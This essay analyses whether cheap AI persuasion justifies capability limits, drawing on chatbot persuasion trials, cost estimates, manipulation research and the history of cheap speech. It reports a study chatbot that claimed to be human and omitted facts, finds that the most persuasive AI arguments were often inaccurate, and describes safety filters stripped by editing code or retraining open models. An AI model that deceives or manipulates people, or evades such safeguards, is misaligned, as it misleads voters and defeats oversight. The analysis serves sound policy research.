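# Near-zero-cost persuasion and the case for capability limits on AI

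## What is near-zero-cost persuasion, and what would a capability limit restrict?

Near-zero-cost persuasion is persuasion in which each additional message or conversation costs almost nothing to produce, even if reaching a listener is expensive. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, made it possible because they can write arguments and answer objections for as long as someone keeps typing. Some people see this as a reason to limit what AI systems can do. Others would leave the systems as they are and limit who uses them, how fast and for what purposes, or would rely on societies' existing defences against propaganda and fraud.

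One example of near-zero-cost persuasion comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued to paid survey participants that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that American states charge their own residents. One participant objected that the money should go first to people who had followed the law. The chatbot called this a fair point and replied that many of these students grew up in the state and that their families often pay local taxes. It then asked whether the participant would be open to hearing why so many of them have no legal route to take, and the participant said yes. In the median conversation, the chatbot wrote 258 words over five turns. In a separate trial with people who had answered an ad, the computing for each conversation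 cost about five cents. The chatbot moved opinion about as far as a video of a teacher making the same case. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that newer models are more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

### The four steps of persuasion

Five cents pays only for producing the message. Before a message changes anyone's mind, someone also has to deliver it to an inbox, a feed or a chat window, and the recipient has to give it attention and accept it at least in part. Chen and colleagues use a shorter version from the political scientist John Zaller: people first receive a message and then accept or reject it. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) identify four points where a defender could interrupt the process: when a developer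 builds the model, when a propagandist gets access to it, when the output spreads, and when an audience forms beliefs. The first two belong to production. Belief formation covers both attention and acceptance, which need separating because people ignore many messages that would have convinced them.

In the ad trial, an ad offering a dollar for a chat reached 8,253 people on Meta's platforms and led to 73 conversations with at least two statements from the user. The trial's analysis assumes that a chat raises support by a lasting five percentage points, which would mean the ad won over about four people. The number of people persuaded is the number reached multiplied by the share who chat and the effect of each chat, so a campaign that can generate a million conversations for free still persuades nobody if nobody opens the chat.

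This is why Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult one. An obvious exception is a company that already runs a popular chatbot. Its users start conversations on their own, so delivering messages to them and getting their attention costs the company almost nothing extra.

Researchers have not always measured acceptance well. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the experiments, defines persuasion as an intentional attempt to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a specified direction, with some human outcome as evidence. The better experiments assign people at random to a persuasive conversation or a control group and compare their opinions afterwards. A cheaper method is to ask raters how persuasive a message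 seems. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings when it assessed its o1 model in 2024, because they rarely match how much a message persuades people. A rule that holds back models above a certain level of persuasiveness would have the same flaws as the measure it uses.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is any change in what people believe or do that comes from communicating with them. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, instead of giving them reasons they can inspect. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rationally persuasive AI output, which supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, from manipulative output, which exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents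 information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Coercion, which works by threats, falls outside both.

The same authors concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", and most real persuasion does mix the two. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body.

Philosophers also have no test that sorts the pure cases into manipulative and non-manipulative influence. One popular candidate counts an influence as manipulative if it bypasses rationality. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that this misses peer pressure and charm, which can work on people whose reasoning is sound. It would also count ordinary testimony as manipulation, because we believe most of what others tell us without consciously weighing it, yet we don't think a stranger who gives us directions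 is manipulating us. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) adds the example of graphic pictures of diseased lungs in anti-smoking campaigns, which give smokers no new information, though it is far from clear that they manipulate anyone.

The tuition chatbot is a hard case too. It gave reasons that anyone could have looked up. But it was also instructed to build rapport through vulnerability and to acknowledge the participant's emotions, and it said that legal status requires an employer's sponsorship, leaving out routes through family or asylum. Chen and colleagues also ran two versions of the chatbot, one that introduced itself as an AI and one that claimed to be human, which is plain deception. The deception made no difference to the result, with an estimated gap between the two versions of 0.00 on a five-point scale.

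It matters whether a rule targets the method of persuasion or its result. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish process harm from outcome harm. In their view, manipulation always causes process harm, because it fails to respect the person's capacity to deliberate, but it causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and leaves the person worse off. European law puts more weight on outcomes. The EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

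Software can scan a model's output for manipulative tactics before release, but a filter that removed every such tactic might leave the model about as persuasive as before. Akbulut and colleagues ran a study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India on public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked to a version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro instructed to use specific manipulative tactics, others talked to a version given a hidden goal but told not to deceive, and a control group read information cards. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

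Factual claims also blur the line between giving reasons and misrepresenting information. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that arguments packed with information persuaded people most, and that the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate. A chatbot that makes twenty checkable claims, four of them false, is doing both, and hardly anyone checks twenty claims during a conversation.

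A rule against manipulation would have the right target, but experts disagree on how to identify manipulation. For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed expert review, also discusses forms of persuasion that some would regard as neutral or beneficial. A rule limiting persuasive ability would be easier to apply, because experiments can measure how persuasive a system is, but it would also restrict coaching and quit-smoking programmes whose users want to be persuaded.

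### Six kinds of limit

A capability limit is a rule or decision that keeps an AI system from having a given level of persuasive ability, or from being released to the public with it. A deployment restriction leaves the ability intact and limits who may use the system, for what purposes, how fast, or through which channels. The six measures below cover most of what people have proposed.

| Limit | Example | Steps it acts on | Kind |
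|---|---|---|---|
| Not training the ability | A developer keeps click-through data and other signals of influence out of training | Production, acceptance | Capability limit |
| Withholding release above a measured threshold | A company holds back a model that moves beliefs too far in tests | Production, acceptance | Capability limit |
| Training the model to refuse or to stay accurate | The model declines to write posts for fake accounts, or learns to avoid false claims | Production, acceptance | Capability limit, though a leaky one |
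| Capping speed or volume | A provider limits how many messages an account can generate in an hour | Production, delivery | Deployment restriction |
| Restricting users and uses | A provider checks customers' identities and bars known scammers | Production | Deployment restriction |
| Requiring disclosure | The chatbot has to open with the statement that it is an AI | Acceptance | Deployment restriction |

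Google already uses a release threshold of this kind. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a protocol for severe risks, includes a "harmful manipulation level 1", which Google labels exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, to a degree that could reasonably lead to severe harm. Google then adds safeguards and releases the model once an internal body judges the remaining risk acceptable, based partly on whether competitors' public models can already do the same. The threshold therefore works as a capability limit only while Google holds the model back. After release, Google relies on the safeguards, several of which, such as user verification and account moderation, are deployment restrictions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes a chapter to an assessment against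 the threshold.

A threshold for manipulation may in practice be a threshold for persuasion, because of how it would be measured. Akbulut and colleagues, whose methods Google used for its Gemini 3 results, call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because the shifts they record may come from honest argument as well as from manipulation.

Refusal training and accuracy training are the most borderline capability limits. They count because they change the model itself, during post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text, when developers shape how it behaves. But a model that refuses to write propaganda usually still has the ability to, and anyone who holds an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can retrain it to comply. Sometimes removing a safeguard takes less effort than that. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell,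 2023) notes that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Accuracy training rules out false claims but still allows slanted selections of true ones. Goldstein and colleagues warn that a more truthful model may even be more persuasive, and so more useful to a propagandist.

Some writers on AI policy define capability restrictions more broadly. Anderljung and Hazell include identity checks, content filters and control over computing hardware, because each affects what a would-be wrongdoer can do. Their conclusion that some capability restrictions are justified therefore extends to measures that the table lists as deployment restrictions.

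### The argument for limits

The reasoning that leads from cheap persuasion to limits on AI has five premises.

1. The cost of persuading people one message at a time used to restrain mass persuasion.
2. AI removes that cost.
3. Existing remedies for harmful persuasion, among them counterspeech (answering false or harmful speech with more speech), depended on that cost.
4. Other remedies are insufficient.
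5. Limiting AI would restore the restraint at an acceptable cost.

If all five premises hold, near-zero-cost persuasion strengthens the case for limits. Whether it strengthens the case for *capability* limits depends on what premise 4 includes. Rate caps, identity checks and disclosure rules are also remedies, and someone who thinks they are enough can accept the first three premises and still oppose making AI systems less capable.

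Premise 1 is a claim about the past. Anderljung and Hazell make a version of it for fake images, which took a long time to produce and usually reached few people, so there was less need to intervene. The relevant evidence is what propagandists and advertisers spent, and what happened when an earlier technology cut the price of sending a message. Testing Premise 2 requires price data on each of the four steps, since AI could make production free and leave attention as expensive as ever. It also requires persuasion experiments, because cheap messages don't remove a restraint if they convince nobody.

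Premise 3 needs evidence that past remedies worked and an explanation of why. If spam filters or public rebuttals succeeded because senders were few and slow, cheap production threatens them. If they succeeded for some other reason, it may not, and the defender's costs may have fallen as well. The relevant evidence includes the history of spam, legal doctrine on counterspeech and experiments with corrections. Premise 4 needs comparative evidence from trials and field data on labels, rate caps and identity checks.

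Premise 5 makes two claims. The first is that limits would work, which depends on whether training can remove persuasive ability, whether open-weight models would supply it anyway, and what the law allows governments to restrict. The second is that they would not cost too much. For this Anderljung and Hazell offer a formula, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. In slightly simplified form:

(harm from misuse ÷ value of legitimate use) × (share of the harm removed ÷ share of the value removed)

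The product of the two ratios is the harm a limit prevents divided by the benefit it destroys, so a limit does more good than harm when the product is above 1. If legitimate AI persuasion does four times as much good as misuse does harm, the first ratio is one quarter, and the percentage cut in misuse has to be more than four times the percentage cut in legitimate use. An identity check that stops mostly scammers might achieve that. Training a model to argue badly weakens it for health services and fraudsters alike, so the second ratio is near 1, and the limit would be worthwhile only if misuse did more harm than legitimate use did good. Anderljung and Hazell accept that capability restrictions are often a blunt tool for this reason. They defend them where the potential harm is large, later interventions are inadequate, and the restrictions can be targeted at misuse.

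## Which costs of persuasion has AI removed?

AI has removed most of the labour cost of writing persuasive messages and holding persuasive conversations. It has done much less about the cost of getting someone to listen, which is usually the larger expense. A simple formula combines the two:

cost per persuaded person = (cost of obtaining a conversation + cost of generating it) ÷ share of listeners persuaded

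The cost of obtaining a conversation covers delivery and attention, and the share persuaded measures acceptance.

### A worked example

Chen and colleagues paid Meta $199.74 for ads that invited people to talk to a chatbot, and 55 people typed at least one statement to it. The ads therefore cost $3.63 per conversation, and computing added about $0.05, for a total of $3.68. The researchers assume a lasting effect of five points, based on the tuition experiment, where the gain was about 13 points right after the chat and about five a month later. At five points, one listener in twenty is persuaded, so the cost per persuaded voter is $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74.

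That $74 would fall to about $73 if computing were free and rise to about $83 if computing cost ten times as much. The price of running a model, which changes with every release, therefore hardly affects the total. The model's persuasiveness matters far more, because a chatbot that persuaded one listener in ten would halve the cost to $37.

Chen and colleagues tried two other ways of finding listeners. Offering people a dollar for a chat brought in 102 conversations for $96.35 in ads and $168 in gift cards, or $2.64 per conversation and $53 per persuaded voter. Counting only the 73 conversations that went beyond one statement raises the cost per persuaded voter to about $73. The cheapest route was Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, at $2.39 per conversation, or $48 per persuaded voter.

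For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimate that video advertising costs $100 per persuaded voter. According to Hedrih's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (2026), their paper has since appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* with almost the same range for chatbots, $48 to $75.

### Is AI really cheaper than advertising?

The $100 figure depends heavily on an assumption about how much of the persuasive video's effect in the experiment would survive in a real YouTube ad. Participants had to watch the video and were told to pay careful attention, but YouTube viewers get no such instructions. Chen and colleagues therefore asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners to estimate how much of the effect would remain. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

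They used the 1% figure because campaign contact often has minimal effects in field experiments and experts tend to overestimate how persuasive messages are. This shrinks a 5-point effect to 0.05 points. Practitioners put the price of ads in the 2024 election at about $50 per 1,000 views, or five cents a view, so persuading one person costs about $100 ($0.05 ÷ 0.0005).

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not apply this discount to the chatbot. If 14% of the experimental effect survives, which is the experts' median estimate, advertising costs about $7 per persuaded voter and a chatbot costs over $500 by the first Meta route. Even with no discount, the chatbot costs $74, about ten times as much as the discounted ad. At five cents a view, ads are cheaper than every chatbot route in the trial as long as a little over 2% of their experimental effect survives. Ads are much cheaper in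 Google's own price data, at $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views. At those prices, a persuaded voter costs $5 to $16 even if only 1% of the effect survives.

Treating the two alike probably understates the chatbot's effect. Someone who clicks on an ad and starts typing has already chosen to pay attention, so the chatbot's effect should be discounted less. But some discount is due, because when Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, they found that people from Prolific were more willing to engage than people from Meta. The size of that discount is a guess, and the claim that chatbots persuade voters more cheaply than ads depends on it and on the 1%.

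Another problem with treating these figures as the cost of a vote is that the experiment measured support for a tuition policy, and many people who change their minds about tuition will still vote for the same candidate. The real cost of a vote is probably higher for both ads and chatbots, but this doesn't change which is cheaper.

Scale is the other constraint. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes under the study's assumptions. Showing the paid Meta ad to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations of at least two statements and 57,000 votes. At the trial's prices, the ads and gift cards would cost about $4.2 million and the computing less than $60,000. The 57,000 figure may be too high, because a university ran these ads and people tend to respond more readily to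 universities than to other sponsors. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people, which would gain 21,000 votes if 1% of the effect remains and nearly 300,000 if 14% does.

### Delivery was already cheap

Text messages are a cheaper way to reach voters than ads, but AI did not make them cheap. In Kansas, KMUW (2018) reported that a campaign text could cost two cents or less. By 2026 the price was as low as one cent, according to Red River Radio's *The Flood of Campaign Texting Well Underway on Election Eve* (2026). Mesmer's *Political texts are surging in 2026* (2026) reported that campaigns were sending tens of billions of texts.

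A campaign text costs more than its advertised price once replies, support, hidden fees and the quality of the phone list are counted, according to *Do You Know How Much You're Really Spending Per Text?*, a guide from RumbleUp, which sells campaign texting. Delivered texts may also go unread. Many voters have begun to ignore them, and Apple now filters some out of the main inbox, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. Jessica Alter, who chairs a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, that texting used to work until campaigns overused it. Low prices are part of the reason for that overuse, so cheap texting can make it harder to get voters' attention.

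AI changed phone calls more, because a call needs someone to do the talking. In 2023, an AI caller named Ashley made thousands of calls to likely primary voters for a congressional candidate (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *A Pa. congressional candidate became the first in the world to use*, 2023). After robocalls in Joe Biden's cloned voice told New Hampshire voters to skip the 2024 primary, American regulators outlawed unsolicited calls with AI voices.

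### Where cheap generation does matter

In campaign texting, a person almost always writes and sends the first message, and AI handles the replies because they, unlike the first message, need individual attention. Andrew Missey, co-founder of the AI texting company Convos, argues in *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach* (2026) that the hard part of texting 100,000 people was always answering the 20,000 who might write back.

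At $20 an hour, a paid worker who spends ten minutes on each conversation costs roughly $3.33 per conversation in wages, or about $67,000 for 20,000 conversations. Ten minutes is realistic if the worker has to type about as much as the chatbot did in the tuition experiment. At five cents each, the AI would hold the same 20,000 conversations for $1,000. The difference would be smaller if workers handled several chats at once, but the AI would still cost less.

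How much this matters depends on what the persuader pays to reach people. *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (Wisconsin Public Radio, 2026) reports that a group supporting a Wisconsin judicial candidate texted 1.1 million voters and got over 10,000 replies. If each text cost one cent, each conversation cost about $1.10 to obtain. The table compares human and AI replies, assuming that both persuade one listener in twenty, with no reduction for real-world conditions.

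| How the persuader reaches people | Cost of obtaining a conversation | Cost per persuaded person, human replies | Cost per persuaded person, AI replies | How many times cheaper AI is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta ad | $3.63 | $139 | $74 | 1.9 |
| Campaign text | $1.10 | $89 | $23 | 3.9 |
| A chatbot company's existing users | $0 | $67 | $1 | 67 |

Switching from human replies to AI cuts costs by a larger share for persuaders who pay less for attention. A campaign that pays to reach people through Meta roughly halves its costs, while a company whose users come to it cuts them by more than 98%.

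The chatbot in the Wisconsin race held its 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. Paid staff would have needed about 1,700 hours for them, by the estimate above. These conversations were what AI added to ordinary campaigning, since the number of AI texts was not unusual. In the same race, America Votes, a coalition of 18 organisations, sent over a million texts, made over 220,000 phone calls and knocked on more than 90,000 doors.

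AI also saves campaigns money on translation. Convos advertises replies within 30 seconds in any language, which would otherwise require bilingual staff on call. This could matter most for small language groups, which are expensive to serve because a translator's fee is spread over few voters.

AI also makes it cheap to write many versions of an argument to test against each other. Argyle and colleagues (2025) recommend language models to researchers as an extremely cost-efficient way to vary an argument while keeping its tone and format constant. A campaign could do the same, and finding a more persuasive version would greatly lower its cost per person persuaded. But the versions still have to be tested on people. By the usual statistical standards, it takes roughly 10,000 people per version to tell an argument that persuades 5% of them from one that persuades 7%. On Prolific, comparing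 two versions would cost about $48,000, including about $1,000 for computing, and five such comparisons would use up nearly the whole American panel. A company with millions of users could run the test on them for little more than the cost of the computing.

AI may save the most money on fake personas. Posting on social media is free, so the main expense of running a hundred personas used to be paying people to write their posts and keep their stories consistent. A language model can do both. The operator still needs accounts that survive the platform's checks and posts that its ranking system shows to people, so reach remains uncertain. Chen and colleagues tested only chatbots, but they say that flooding social media with AI posts may be more cost-effective.

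Some labour costs remain. Nathan Rifkin, who runs a texting company for progressive campaigns, told Javaid that the risks of using generative AI outweigh the benefits, because a chatbot can give voters false information or be led into saying horrific things in the candidate's voice. A campaign that pays staff to check the conversations saves less money.

### Who gains when only production becomes cheap?

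One view is that poorer campaigns gain most. Campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online political advertising in the 2024 election cycle. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* argues that cheap chatbots could give candidates with little money the kind of personal contact with voters that once required large budgets and staff. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a candidate who fits this argument, Ace Parsi, a Democrat running an uphill race in West Virginia. He calls himself "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters.

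The prices support this view up to a point. American campaigns can get phone numbers from voter files, so a small campaign doesn't need an audience of its own. Texting 100,000 voters costs about $1,000, and at the Wisconsin reply rate the AI would hold about 900 conversations for another $45. Staff would need about 150 hours to do the same work, which a campaign with two employees can't spare. But a richer opponent can buy the same chatbot for the same few cents per conversation. Once both sides have one, the advantage goes to whoever can reach more people and hold their attention, and money still helps with that.

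Companies that already have an audience are in a stronger position than either campaign. A conversation costs them about five cents, which is what Chen and colleagues' practitioners paid for a single view of a video ad. Newer models are more persuasive than ads, so these companies should spend less per person persuaded. The main chatbots had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025. If one in a hundred of them asked a political question, there would be 1.2 million conversations in a day, more than Chen and colleagues' Meta ad would produce if it reached half of all American adults.

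WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) reports that voters now ask candidates whether what ChatGPT said about them is true, and some campaigns use a service called Campsight to monitor the answers that ChatGPT and Google's AI give. In California's primary for governor, Tom Steyer spent more than $200 million of his own money and came third. A case study by the progressive group Run for Something, reported by Stocktonia, found that chatbots had ranked him sixth among candidates on the cost of living and on education funding, and it counted such answers among the reasons for his defeat. The rankings don't show how many votes he lost that way, and they aren't evidence that any company meant to hurt him. But they reached voters who had asked for them, at no cost to Steyer's rivals.

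## What did earlier debates about cheap speech and scarce attention predict?

Long before chatbots, several writers predicted that when messages became cheap, attention would be the scarce resource in persuasion. Some expected freer debate, while others thought governments and mobs would use cheap messages to drown out their critics.

### Herbert Simon on attention

The economist Herbert Simon made the basic argument in a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length. Information uses up its recipients' attention, so a world rich in information is short of attention, much as a world full of rabbits is short of lettuce. Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the recipient. Simon told his friends to include their reading time when working out what a newspaper cost them. If a $3 paper takes an hour to read and the reader's time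 is worth $20 an hour, the total cost is $23, and giving the paper away would save the reader only 13%.

Of the four steps of persuasion, he thought broadcasting and the photocopier had made production and delivery cheap, but not attention. Recent prices support his view. In the Meta ad trial, finding a listener accounted for nearly all of the cost of a conversation.

He also argued that a new information system reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. By that test, an AI reduces the demand when it condenses fifty emails into a paragraph, but not when it writes the fifty emails.

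He worried less about individuals. People had always met fast talkers they couldn't refute on the spot, and they had learned to wait until the next day, when they could find the hole in the argument. His father's version of the rule was "Never sign in the presence of a salesman." But he was mostly thinking of information that piles up by accident, and gave little attention to people who might produce too much of it on purpose.

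### Volokh on cheap speech

The law professor Eugene Volokh (1995), in *Cheap Speech and What It Will Do*, blamed the high cost of speaking for the mass media's bias towards the rich and the bland. Publishers had to pay for printing and compete for shelf space, so they chose work that would sell widely. Volokh predicted that computer networks would remove most of this cost. Speakers would no longer need a publisher's approval, and listeners could choose from almost everything ever recorded or written. As early examples, he cited a University of Alabama student who had gained 62,000 subscribers for an email course about the internet while spending little money, and an online debate between candidates in Minnesota that had drawn an audience of 500.

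Volokh thought speech was becoming cheap to deliver, and that text and music were also becoming cheap to produce, though good television would remain expensive to make. He didn't think attention would become less scarce. In a 1995 passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy as *Setting the Wayback Machine to 1995* (2025), he warned that making speech available to the whole world does not mean the world will hear it. He expected reviewers, word of mouth and personalised newspapers to help people choose. He also expected some harm. People might avoid views they disliked and have fewer facts in common with their neighbours, and politicians could make arguments to small groups that they would rather not make in public.

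Many of these predictions came true. Richard Hasen, who later became a leading critic of cheap speech, wrote on his Election Law Blog in 2018 that Volokh had foreseen streaming services, tablets for reading and the collapse of newspapers' classified advertising. But Volokh was wrong about junk email. He told readers in a footnote not to fear it, because their computers would print only messages they had subscribed to.

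His bigger mistake was to think that if one online service refused to carry something, competitors would quickly take it up, because starting a service would be cheap. Starting one did become cheap, but attracting an audience did not, and most people gathered on a few platforms. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Return to Intermediary Control*, part of a 2021 reassessment, he acknowledged that much of the control over speech had passed to the people running Facebook, Google and Twitter. He called this control more oligarchical than ever, although it is also looser. Facebook removes a tiny fraction of what people try to post, while newspaper editors printed only what they chose to fit on their pages.

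### Wu on speech as censorship

By 2017, the legal scholar Tim Wu thought cheap speech had become a means of censorship. *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?* begins with Herbert Simon's point that attention is scarce. If so, a censor can target listeners' attention instead of silencing speakers.

Wu describes two main techniques, flooding and troll armies. Flooding means sending so many messages that they drown out others or overwhelm the reader. In 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on its internet rules, someone used software to submit fake ones under more than 100,000 stolen identities. A troll army is a crowd that abuses critics until they stop speaking. Russia's government pioneered this technique, partly with full-time staff, and hid its role. Private mobs can have the same effect. The writer Lindy West described harassment that arrived faster than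 she could keep up with, and she eventually left social media.

Like Volokh, Wu thought production and delivery had become cheap. But a persuader has to win attention and then acceptance, whereas a flood of messages can succeed even if nobody believes them, as long as it takes up time or space that other messages needed. Cheap production therefore matters more for flooding than for winning votes.

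The First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, does little about either technique. Wu traces its modern interpretation to the arrests of dissidents during the First World War. Judges assumed that speakers were few, that listeners had time for them, and that the main danger was a government that punished speech. The amendment restrains only the government, so it doesn't apply to private mobs or foreign states. It doesn't stop official propaganda either, since courts treat that as the government's own speech. It can also hinder a remedy, because a law against flooding restricts speech.

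Wu suggests prosecuting trolls under stalking and threat laws, and holding officials responsible when they direct mobs at their critics. He also raises the possibility of requiring platforms to remove fake users. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which published his essay, also published responses to it. In one, a critic objects to the word "obsolete", arguing that these newer threats stand out only because the First Amendment has dealt so well with older ones. Another, more sympathetic response agrees with Wu that the legal tools that protected the *New York Times* in the 1960s cannot stop troll armies and floods.

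### Evidence from China

The best evidence that a government floods deliberately comes from *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (2017), by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and the political scientist Margaret Roberts. Observers had long suspected China of hiring as many as two million people to defend it online under false names, and called them the 50-cent party after a rumoured fee of 50 Chinese cents (about eight American cents) per post. King, Pan and Roberts used emails leaked from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people. From 2,341 emails sent in 2013 and 2014, they extracted 43,757 posts by government commentators. They used these to identify similar posts elsewhere, and estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year.

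Most of the posts cheered for China, its revolutionary history or other symbols of the regime, and almost none argued with anyone. Their timing was closely coordinated. Chinese internet users had expected the posts to be more argumentative. In a sample of posts by people whom others had accused of belonging to the 50-cent party, 65% taunted foreign countries or argued about politics, and only 5% were cheerleading.

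King and colleagues conclude that the government aims to draw attention away from subjects and events that might lead people to organise. They infer this from the content and timing of the posts, which are better evidence of the government's strategy than of its success. Wu goes further and says that flooding can be just as effective as older forms of censorship.

The Chinese case also shows that a large state could afford flooding before AI. At the rumoured eight cents each, 448 million posts would cost about $36 million a year. King and colleagues found that the rumour was wrong, so this is only a rough guide to scale, but few governments would struggle to pay that much. Cheaper writing matters more to small groups that could never have paid for such an operation.

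Wu also claimed that direct punishment of speakers was going out of favour, even in countries without strong traditions of free speech. The evidence for this is weaker. King and colleagues describe a Chinese state that still blocks foreign platforms and stops discussions that could lead to collective action, so flooding has supplemented older controls there without replacing them. In the United States, the journalist Mathew Ingram wrote in 2025 that the Trump administration and its allies were going to extreme lengths to police speech about the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk.

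### Hasen on the marketplace of ideas

Free-speech law relies heavily on the idea of a marketplace in which true claims eventually beat false ones, and on Justice Louis Brandeis's view that the remedy for bad speech is more speech. Hasen rejected the first idea in his 2022 book *Cheap Speech*, warning that it is wrong to assume the marketplace corrects itself. He repeats the warning in a reply to his critics, *What If Nothing Is Enough to Save Us from the Scourge* (Hasen, 2022).

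Hasen draws on the economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one, or "lemon", will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars then stop selling, which lowers the average quality and the price further. Something similar could happen with news. If readers can't tell careful reporting from made-up stories, they have less reason to pay for the reporting, and made-up stories cost less to produce. In Hasen's account, false claims have become cheap to produce and deliver, while voters find it harder to decide which claims to accept.

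Most of Hasen's remedies would help voters judge what they see. He wants better disclosure of who funds campaigns, labels on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), and a ban on using detailed personal data to target political ads. He would prohibit only a few kinds of election speech, chiefly foreign spending and lies about when, where and how to vote. *First Amendment Governance* (2025) proposes similar measures and calls them necessarily modest, given what American courts allow. Hasen concedes that his remedies may not be enough.

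The law professor Guy Charles argued in a symposium on the book that the problem lies more in demand than in supply. He says many voters aren't looking for accurate information and prefer claims that suit their party. If he is right, the used-car model fits badly, because it assumes that buyers want to avoid lemons. Making falsehoods more expensive to produce would also change little.

Hasen's main example is the false claim that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election, which led to the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. He warned that disinformation could help someone steal the next election. The 2024 election did not test that warning, because the losing candidate conceded the following day. The 2020 example is also weaker evidence about cheap speech than it seems, because the main source of the claim was Donald Trump, who as sitting president would have had an audience whatever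 speech cost. Cheap delivery did let him reach his supporters without going through editors.

### What the critics leave out

Cheap speech also let far more people be heard. In his 2021 reassessment, *What Cheap Speech Has Done*, Volokh writes that the old media's gatekeeping "shut out much good material" along with the bad. Alan Chen (2021), in *Cheap Speech Creation*, adds that easy-to-use tools cut the cost of creating speech as well as distributing it, which brought in a larger and more varied group of speakers. *How Cheap Speech Underserves and Overheats Democracy* (2021) argues that cheap speech has failed democracy in important ways, but acknowledges that people can now communicate and collaborate with unprecedented ease.

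The old gatekeepers made serious mistakes too. In 2004, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* accepted fake memos about President George W. Bush's service in the National Guard as genuine. During the First World War, the American government ran a propaganda agency of more than 150,000 people, which gave newspapers guidelines and pressed them to run its material. Wu thinks this probably restricted the mainstream press more than the arrests of dissidents did. But CBS had a reputation to lose, and its mistake embarrassed it publicly, while an anonymous account that spreads a forgery risks very little. These failures therefore don't show that losing editors was harmless.

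Others reply that people always panic about new media. Techdirt's *Free Speech Experts* puts the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's warnings about social media in a tradition of moral panic as old as democracy. Past false alarms are a good reason to demand evidence, but they can't show that the current alarm is false. Volokh told readers not to fear junk email, but it became a real problem.

### Cost as an unwritten regulation

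Volokh's 2021 reassessment lists four possibilities for controlling public speech: government regulation, high cost, private intermediaries, or almost no control. The First Amendment rules out most government regulation, and the internet weakened cost as a control. People who find having almost no control unacceptable therefore ask platforms to limit speech as high costs once did.

American law, for example, mainly deterred libel by letting victims sue for damages, which worked against publishers because they had money to lose. Now people with few assets can spread the same libel worldwide, and suing them is rarely worthwhile. Volokh reports that courts have responded by issuing more orders that forbid particular statements, and that about a dozen states still bring a combined 20 to 30 criminal libel cases a year.

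In 1995, Volokh considered what would happen to unsolicited mail once sending it was nearly free. The Supreme Court had called the short trip from mailbox to trash can an acceptable burden, but he suspected that it might stop being acceptable. If throwing away an unwanted letter takes five seconds, ten letters a day take less than a minute, and a thousand take 83 minutes. Each letter is as harmless as before, but postage used to keep the number down. Without that limit, lawmakers may need a new rule just to preserve the protection people already had.

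The obvious objection to this reasoning is that if a fall in the cost of speech were enough to justify a new restriction, the British government would have had a good case for restricting cheap print in the 1790s. It prosecuted Thomas Paine in 1792 for attacking monarchy. According to *Watch What You Say*, the prosecutor, Sir Archibald Macdonald, worried most that cheap editions would reach people who knew little of such subjects and could not "correct as they go along". Paine's lawyer, Thomas Erskine, answered that a citizen must be free to address a whole nation, but he lost the case.

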